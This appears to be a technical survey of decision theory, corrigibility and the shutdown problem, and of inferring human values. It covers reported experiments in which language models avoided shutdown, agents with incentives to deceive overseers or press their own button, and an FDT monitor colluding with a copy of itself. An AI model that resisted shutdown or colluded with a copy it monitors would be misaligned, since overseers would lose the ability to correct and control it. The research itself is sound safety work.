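Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself in another room. Each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets \$1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets \$1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets \$1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that it can't affect the copy and that defecting earns an extra \$1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets \$1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy will cooperate.

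Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rule under which an agent cooperates with its copy, takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the agent's function outputs "cooperate", so does the copy's. An accurate predictor models the function, so her prediction also depends on its output. The lesion involves no model of the agent, so an FDT agent disregards the correlation between smoking and cancer.

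The three rules differ in one term:

$$\text{EDT: } \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{Act} = a)$$

$$\text{CDT: } \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{Act} = a))$$

$$\text{FDT: } \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{FDT} = a))$$

$V$ is the value of the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's $do$ operator sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. A CDT agent applies it to its own physical action, and an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision function.

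An earlier relative of FDT is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might face, by picking the one that looked best before it observed anything. This matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers it a lift if it will pay her \$1,000 in the city. A CDT or EDT agent would gain nothing by paying once it reached the city, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it to die. A UDT or FDT agent pays, because a policy of paying was well worth \$1,000 before the ride.

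| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | Takes box B only | Cooperates | Doesn't pay |
| Causal (CDT) | Takes both boxes | Defects | Doesn't pay |
| Updateless (UDT) | Takes box B only | Cooperates | Pays |
| Functional (FDT) | Takes box B only | Cooperates | Pays |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy in advance is not enough for an agent to cooperate with its copy. The agent must also treat its choice as determining what the copy does, because its policy has no physical effect on the copy's policy.

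### Logical counterfactuals

An FDT agent has to know what else would be different if its decision function had a different output. This requires logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation takes a diagram of logical dependencies as an input. Pearl explained how to learn what causes what from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to learn logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

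The diagram is obvious when the other player is an exact copy of the agent, but much less so when the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers an opponent whose choice matches the agent's 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then be worth \$800,000 and defecting \$201,000, so an FDT agent should cooperate. The arithmetic is easy given the 80%, but the agent needs to know how much of the match would persist if its own function gave a different output, and it can't learn that from an observed correlation.

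The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can go badly wrong even when no one else is involved. The agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and can reason about itself. *Embedded Agency* describes a version of this agent that looks for a proof that if it takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0. The agent takes the \$5 if it finds a proof and the \$10 otherwise.

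Such a proof exists, though it seems impossible. Suppose the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the \$10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5 without making a logical error.

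Making the agent uncertain about its actions does not reliably solve the problem. An agent that nearly always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, and it might keep turning left for that reason without learning anything about what is on the right.

The agent could instead try each action at random now and then, but what it learns this way may not apply when it takes the same action habitually. For example, a security guard whose employer is an excellent judge of character might profit from one unpredictable theft, but he would lose his job if he were the kind of guard who steals.

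### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem makes the five-and-ten agent lose money, but it can also help agents cooperate. Suppose that two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each program can read the other's source code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different program. A simple example is two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This cooperation is fragile. Critch notes that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. If the programs instead simulate each other, they never finish, as in rock-paper-scissors.

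Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev had shown that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let $A$ mean that the first FairBot cooperates, let $B$ mean that the second does, and let $\Box$ mean "it is provable that". From the way the programs work,

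$$\Box B \rightarrow A \quad \text{and} \quad \Box A \rightarrow B.$$

A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each part, so

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B).$$

Standard arithmetic can prove this line, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $A \wedge B$. Both programs are searching for a proof of cooperation, so they find this one and cooperate. This rules out mutual defection, which looks just as self-consistent at first. The FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different formal systems.

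FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so the guarantee holds as long as every statement provable in arithmetic is true.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger formal system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this defection by noting that people don't feel they owe a favour to every unconditional cooperator, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to make them sicker.

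This result, one of the clearest in the field, shows that cooperation in a single game can follow from what players prove about each other, without promises or punishment. It doesn't identify the best program to submit, because for any two programs of this kind that behave differently, there is a third program that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The setup also requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the versions with limited proof searches may need extremely long computations.

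The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually simple, because two players in the same position have an obvious outcome to agree on. Many other games have several outcomes that both players would accept, and each player prefers a different one. Barasz and colleagues' proofs provide no way to choose among them. Choosing is harder still when three programs must divide a prize and any two of them can form a majority.

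### Objections to functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer \$1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who predictably refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

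William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs \$100. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. The agent can see the bomb, and a note from the predictor says that she predicted "right". According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because if its function outputs "left", the predictor's simulation almost certainly did the same, and there would be no bomb.

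FDT's defenders can reply that an agent with this policy saves \$100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The same reasoning supports paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people find it sensible. The two sides are partly answering different questions. MacAskill and Schwarz ask which act is best for someone already in the situation, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which way of deciding gets the best results overall. The second question is closer to what AI designers need to know. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

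Schwarz doubts that FDT always wins even by that standard, because someone might set out to punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no theory can win when people penalise agents for using it. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on why. They haven't managed to define fairness exactly. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, as fairness seems to require, but that agent is bound to lose.

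Schwarz also suggests a different way to get the benefits: changing what agents care about. If a prisoner cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own, then staying silent is never the worse choice, and ordinary CDT is enough. Copies of an AI system whose only goal is, say, to cure a disease already want the same thing, so they face no dilemma. This approach would not help two systems with different goals.

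I think the most serious objection concerns logical counterfactuals themselves.

 

In classical logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent's function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" lets one derive that box B is empty and also that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This is fair evidence that useful rules of thumb exist. But mathematicians stop supposing that a conjecture is true once someone refutes it, whereas an FDT agent may have to keep reasoning about an output after it knows that its function gives a different one.

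MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would not, and omits it wherever an ordinary one would show it. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators compute different functions. If it means "positive", they compute the same one. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, so what an FDT agent ought to do may depend on how someone interprets the display.

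A predictor also doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. It might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent would treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a main motivation for the theory. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept this result. That would be consistent, but FDT's advantage would then depend on how the predictor works, and the theory does not yet have a criterion for separating predictors that model the agent's reasoning from those that rely on correlation.

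### Commitments and bargaining

A card game from *Embedded Agency* helps to explain a further problem with UDT. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that it is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent keeps even a low card hidden, because that is the policy it would have chosen before the draw.

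To choose such a policy, the agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation that might arise. Alice can do this because there are only two cards. A realistic agent thinks of new possibilities as it learns, including some its earlier self could not have described. It also learns mathematics, and nobody has worked out which mathematical facts it should ignore when it considers what it would have committed to.

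Commitments cause more trouble when both sides can make them. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide a prize or get nothing. If the first irrevocably demands 90% and the second finds out, the second does best by accepting 10%. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, before thinking carefully or learning what the other has done. If both demand 90%, both get nothing. An agent can refuse such demands, but that refusal is also a commitment, and both get nothing if the other agent has already made its demand.

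Yudkowsky has proposed a partial solution, in which an agent sometimes rejects an unfair offer, just often enough to make greed unprofitable. If the other side demands 60% of the prize, the agent accepts with probability 5/6. The demand then earns 50% on average, no more than an equal split would. The agents don't lose the prize every time one of them makes an unfair offer, but they need to agree on what is fair. If they value the prize differently or contributed different amounts to it, each may sincerely regard the other's idea of a fair offer as greedy.

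### Whether safety depends on decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein think causal reasoning may be powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but they worry that such a system could systematically act in undesirable ways even with the right goals. For example, it might give in to blackmailers who can predict it or fail to cooperate with its own copies.

One response is that a sufficiently capable system will work out decision theory for itself. The theory gives this some support. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that had the chance would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas, because the change would cause later predictors to treat it better. It would keep using CDT in any dilemma already under way, so the decision theory it started with would still matter.

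Soares and Fallenstein's criterion is whether a problem would be unsafe to hand over to machines. Decision theory fits it less well than corrigibility does, because a system with almost any goal has reason to get better at decision theory, just as it has reason to get better at computer vision. The case for solving decision theory in advance is strongest for decisions that can't be undone, such as a binding commitment a system makes before it has improved its reasoning.

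Better decision theory could also make a system less safe. Developers might use one copy of a model to monitor another. If the copies have unintended goals, a CDT monitor might report the other copy, whereas an FDT monitor would have more reason to cooperate with it. Solving decision theory before solving the problem of goals may therefore not make AI safer.

Dai, whose theory started much of this work, now doubts that it deserved such high priority. He thinks one of the field's harmful early assumptions was that researchers had to solve decision theory but could postpone questions about values. He says he argued against this assumption only somewhat, and perhaps not hard enough, because it made his own interests seem centrally important. He still considers decision theory a real problem, but one of many philosophical problems he expects to be hard.

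## Designing an agent that accepts being switched off

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the subject to a toy case called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to find a utility function under which the agent:

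1. shuts down if the programmers press the button;
2. does nothing to prevent them from pressing it;
3. does nothing to cause them to press it, and does not press it itself;
4. builds successors and helpers only if they also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Shutdown becomes a problem only when an agent knows about the shutdown button and can affect whether it is pressed. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of a system too weak to pose this problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them.

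### Why a plain maximiser fails

Most goals are easier to reach if the agent keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of fetching coffee, which an agent can't do if it has been switched off.

The obvious repair is to reward the agent for shutting down, but this removes its incentive to interfere with the button only while the reward exactly equals the utility it expects from normal operation. Suppose it expects 10 units. If shutting down after a press earns it 3, it gains by keeping people away from the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If shutting down earns it 15, it gains by getting the button pressed, and an agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that someone presses it. A reward of 10 removes both incentives until the agent's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, for example, it expects more than 10 units from normal operation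 and again gains by preventing a press.

Soares and colleagues reject adding penalties for deception and for tampering with the shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalties don't cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Utility indifference

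Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility function, $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down, and $a$ the agent's first action. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent maximises $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

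The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. After a press, $f(a)$ is a fixed amount that it can no longer affect, so it maximises $U_S$ by shutting down. Until then, it behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

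That certainty also causes a problem. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do the extra work. Machines that keep running after a press would be very bad according to $U_S$, but $f(a)$ fully compensates the agent for that loss. This violates the condition on successors and helpers.

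The agent also has a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press would be 10, and it builds the arm. This behavior resembles that of the EDT agent that pays a blackmailer to receive good news about termites.

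Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin case. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery failure, because the compensation that stops the agent from resisting shutdown also makes it careless about keeping shutdown possible. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery failure, but his agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

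### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to leave people in control of the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

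Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Being off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

$$\text{act at once: } 0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20 = 8.5$$

$$\text{wait for a faultless human: } 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0 = 9.5$$

$$\text{wait for a human who errs 10\% of the time: } 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 8.45$$

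A human who never errs blocks the action only when it would do harm, so waiting is worth an extra unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But a human who errs one time in ten blocks too many good actions, so the robot does slightly better by ignoring her.

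In this example, deferring is no longer the robot's best choice once the human errs more than about 9.5% of the time. If the robot learns more and puts the chance of harm at only 1%, the limit falls to about 2%. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. Sometimes people want a robot not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it would also stop its adult overseers from switching it off.

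*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that it depends on only five statistics. The game is well understood, but a real robot would also need to be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers gave it the wrong goal and it has no doubts about that goal. Avoiding such mistakes is part of the problem of learning a person's values from behaviour.

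### Preferences with gaps

Thornley asked whether the difficulty comes from utility functions or something more basic. His theorems apply to agents whose preferences meet a few conditions, even if they don't maximise expected utility.

He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent prefers what will happen without a press, it reliably tries to prevent one, and if it prefers what will happen after a press, it tries to cause one. In outline, the proof is that interfering with the button makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely, so an agent that thinks one step ahead and prefers better chances will interfere. The most questionable of the six conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself.

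This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but ordinary preferences rarely allow that. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts among lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with four facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a short life with five facts to that long life. It can therefore be indifferent between each long life and at most one short life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

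Thornley's last theorem shows that a patient agent, one that will give up some success now for more success later, will in some cases also give up some success now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

The counting argument assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. People often violate this. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the law firm offers another \$100 a year. If they had considered the two careers exactly equal, the extra \$100 would have made them prefer law. An agent with incomplete preferences could prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, and have no preference in any of the 36 pairs.

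Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent then does best by choosing at random between lengths and performing well within each. They measure the randomness by

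$$-\sum_l P(l) \log_2 P(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the trajectory has length $l$. This is highest when every available length is equally likely. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents came close to the maximum for both randomness and performance at a given length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this second measure hides a large drawback. A game might last two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays the end. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but the specially trained agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many. This is partly intended, since designers don't want an agent that will do anything to gain more time. But many useful jobs involve staying in operation, and the same training might leave a robot with no reason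 to recharge its battery.

### Proofs of corrigibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward, and its reward is positive in some states that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi's alternative is an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five separate utilities:

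$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

The agent is rewarded, from the largest weight to the smallest, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task never makes up for acting without approval. In a one-round off-switch game with these weights, an agent following any optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

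Much of this follows directly from the design, which gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and gives this utility the largest weight. The agent therefore defers even to a human who often errs, unlike the robot in the original game. Garber and colleagues found in 2025 that giving the human more information can make an ordinary robot less willing to wait, and this design avoids that problem. The drawback is that the agent asks permission before every action.

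Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. Nayebi borrows two conditions from *Human Control* (2023) to guarantee a benefit in the one-round game. The human must switch the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful.

A further theorem covers many rounds. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, and it allows for small errors in the learned utilities and in planning. But it requires certain margins between the weights to exceed

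$$\frac{2M\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible reward in a round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. To satisfy this, the four safety weights must add up to more than five times the threshold. They can't add up to more than $M$, so $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be less than 1, and $\gamma$ less than 1/11. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that care very little about even the next round. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Thornley found between patience and accepting shutdown.

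The theorem assumes that every successor agent inherits the same five utilities. If an outsider might have altered an agent, no program can decide in general whether that agent will ever misbehave.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) drops the condition that an agent must not seek its own shutdown, and instead makes shutdown the agent's goal. The AI runs in an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and can press its shutdown button once it is able to break out. A stronger outer sandbox still contains it. The paper gives an informal theorem that developers would never create a dangerous AI this way. The theorem assumes that an AI would be able to escape the inner sandbox before it could do serious harm, and that its abilities wouldn't jump past that stage. It also assumes that the AI really has the shutdown goal and that people don't push ahead after it shuts down.

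### Whether training can produce such agents

Developers can't write preferences directly into a trained network, so they would have to instil them through training. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained an agent to dislike tampering with its button, because tampering takes so many forms. His own proposal relies on the length of a trajectory, which is easier to measure. His agents might still build helpers that resist shutdown. Defenders reply that such an agent wouldn't give up anything to delay its own shutdown, so it would have no reason to put effort into hiding the helpers, and people would probably notice them. This makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't guarantee that the helpers will obey.

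Thorstad thinks the problem may be less severe than the theorems suggest, because the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes would take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that something was wrong. This is a reasonable account of agents whose goals are roughly right. It gives no reassurance about agents that care little about people's wishes, which are the ones people most need to be able to switch off.

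Experiments have not settled whether language models accept being switched off. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When told to allow it, o3 still avoided it in 2% of trials, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. However, the task was harmless, and the models had little to gain by staying on.

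*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled, which would give them a reason to resist correction. Paul Christiano argues that training that rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, with small errors tending to correct themselves. No existing result shows which view is correct.

Researchers have solved the one-round off-switch game in theory, even for humans who make mistakes, and have worked out how to design an agent that always waits for permission in that game. Nobody has yet shown how to build a patient agent that works without constant approval, accepts shutdown, and ensures that the systems it builds also accept it.

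## Inferring what one person values

A robot that defers to a person because it is unsure what she wants, like the one in the off-switch game, still has to find out. Writing down what she wants is hopeless even for simple tasks. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system told to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps people to use as test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on a great deal of shared human knowledge. A system could instead learn values from data, much as programs learn to recognise cats although nobody can write a rule for what a cat looks like.

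### From behaviour to a reward function

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and searches for a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

The reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it also applies to new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a very similar method from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little data on how Danes would respond to a lower one. By estimating what car owners wanted, economists could calculate that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would make most people better off, raise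 more revenue and reduce pollution. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

To work backwards from behaviour, IRL needs an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to

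$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action and then acts well, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit, she takes the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. She errs more often when the options are close, so an observer can use her mistakes to infer how much better one option is. If she always took the best option, the observer could learn only which one it was.

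Even with this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One can take any function $\Phi$ that assigns numbers to states and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is called potential shaping, and it is like paying someone to climb the stairs and charging her the same amount when she comes down. Over a whole future, the extra terms cancel except for the one that belongs to the starting state, which no choice can affect.

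Behaviour also reveals only the average reward of an action over its possible results. If a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, a person's willingness to press it doesn't show which colour she likes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that these two ambiguities are the only ones left if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the designers have described her environment and discounting correctly. Neither changes how policies rank in that environment. The second matters if the odds of a red light change, but watching her in several environments can help resolve it.

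### A rational person and her opposite

A worse ambiguity appears when nobody knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function, and $p$ is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $p(R)$. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

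$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so a rational person who wants $R$ and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite behave identically.

Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | Her planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Coffee |
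| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are | Either |

More observation does not help. If she pays extra for tea, the second explanation still fits as long as it also reverses the value she places on money. If she says she likes tea, that is just more behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker who disliked tea and wanted to be understood would say the same thing.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so their shortest programs are almost the same length.

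The third explanation may be even simpler. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her policy. Given the policy, a few more instructions can build a planner that always follows it and a reward function that is zero everywhere. This pair is therefore close to the shortest possible explanation in any programming language where such basic operations are short. A realistic account of a person has to contain much more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are simple, but only conjecture that the realistic one is longer.

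A helper who knows nothing about the woman's rationality can't guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible. If he serves tea with probability $q$, his average loss compared with the best choice is $1-q$ if she really wants tea and $q$ if she really wants coffee. The larger of these is at least one half, and the worst possible loss is 1. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this result to any environment.

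Nobody seriously thinks that people are anti-rational, and we regularly infer each other's wishes with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we did not get these from observation alone. The theorem therefore shows that someone has to supply such assumptions, not that a machine can't learn values. The hard cases are less extreme than the tea drinker. If a man stays up every night watching videos and says each morning that he regrets it, a machine needs a way to tell whether his behavior or his stated regret better reflects what he values.

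### Small errors in the assumptions

Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational explanation. But the assumption is false, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. IRL would still be useful if a nearly correct model of people gave a nearly correct reward function.

Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite order. They found that if the designers are even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions, the error can be at least 0.5. A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

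Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the designers assume a discount factor of 0.99, but the person's is 0.98. IRL can't distinguish a reward function from the same function with a shaping term added, if the term uses 0.99. By the person's own discounting, the term no longer quite cancels, and each later arrival in a state $s$ earns a leftover reward of

$$(0.99 - 0.98)\,\Phi(s).$$

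If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, each step spent in the kitchen adds 10 units, which might outweigh everything she actually wants. Her behaviour doesn't limit how large $\Phi$ can be.

A sensible designer would rule out such strange reward functions, and Skalse and Abate agree that this might avoid some of their results. But it is hard to exclude them without also excluding the true reward function.

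Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct small biases that cause large errors, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

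The left side is the expected squared error in the numbers that define the reward function. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the person's true policy $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ is a constant. A more accurate model of people therefore gives a tighter bound on this error. Roughly, the condition requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. In tests on small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including some with data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

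Skalse and Abate object that this proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that nobody knows how often the condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that IRL can work well where designers have good reason to restrict the possible rewards. They don't support relying on it to give a powerful system its values, because those restrictions would be guesses.

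### Identifiability results from 2025 and 2026

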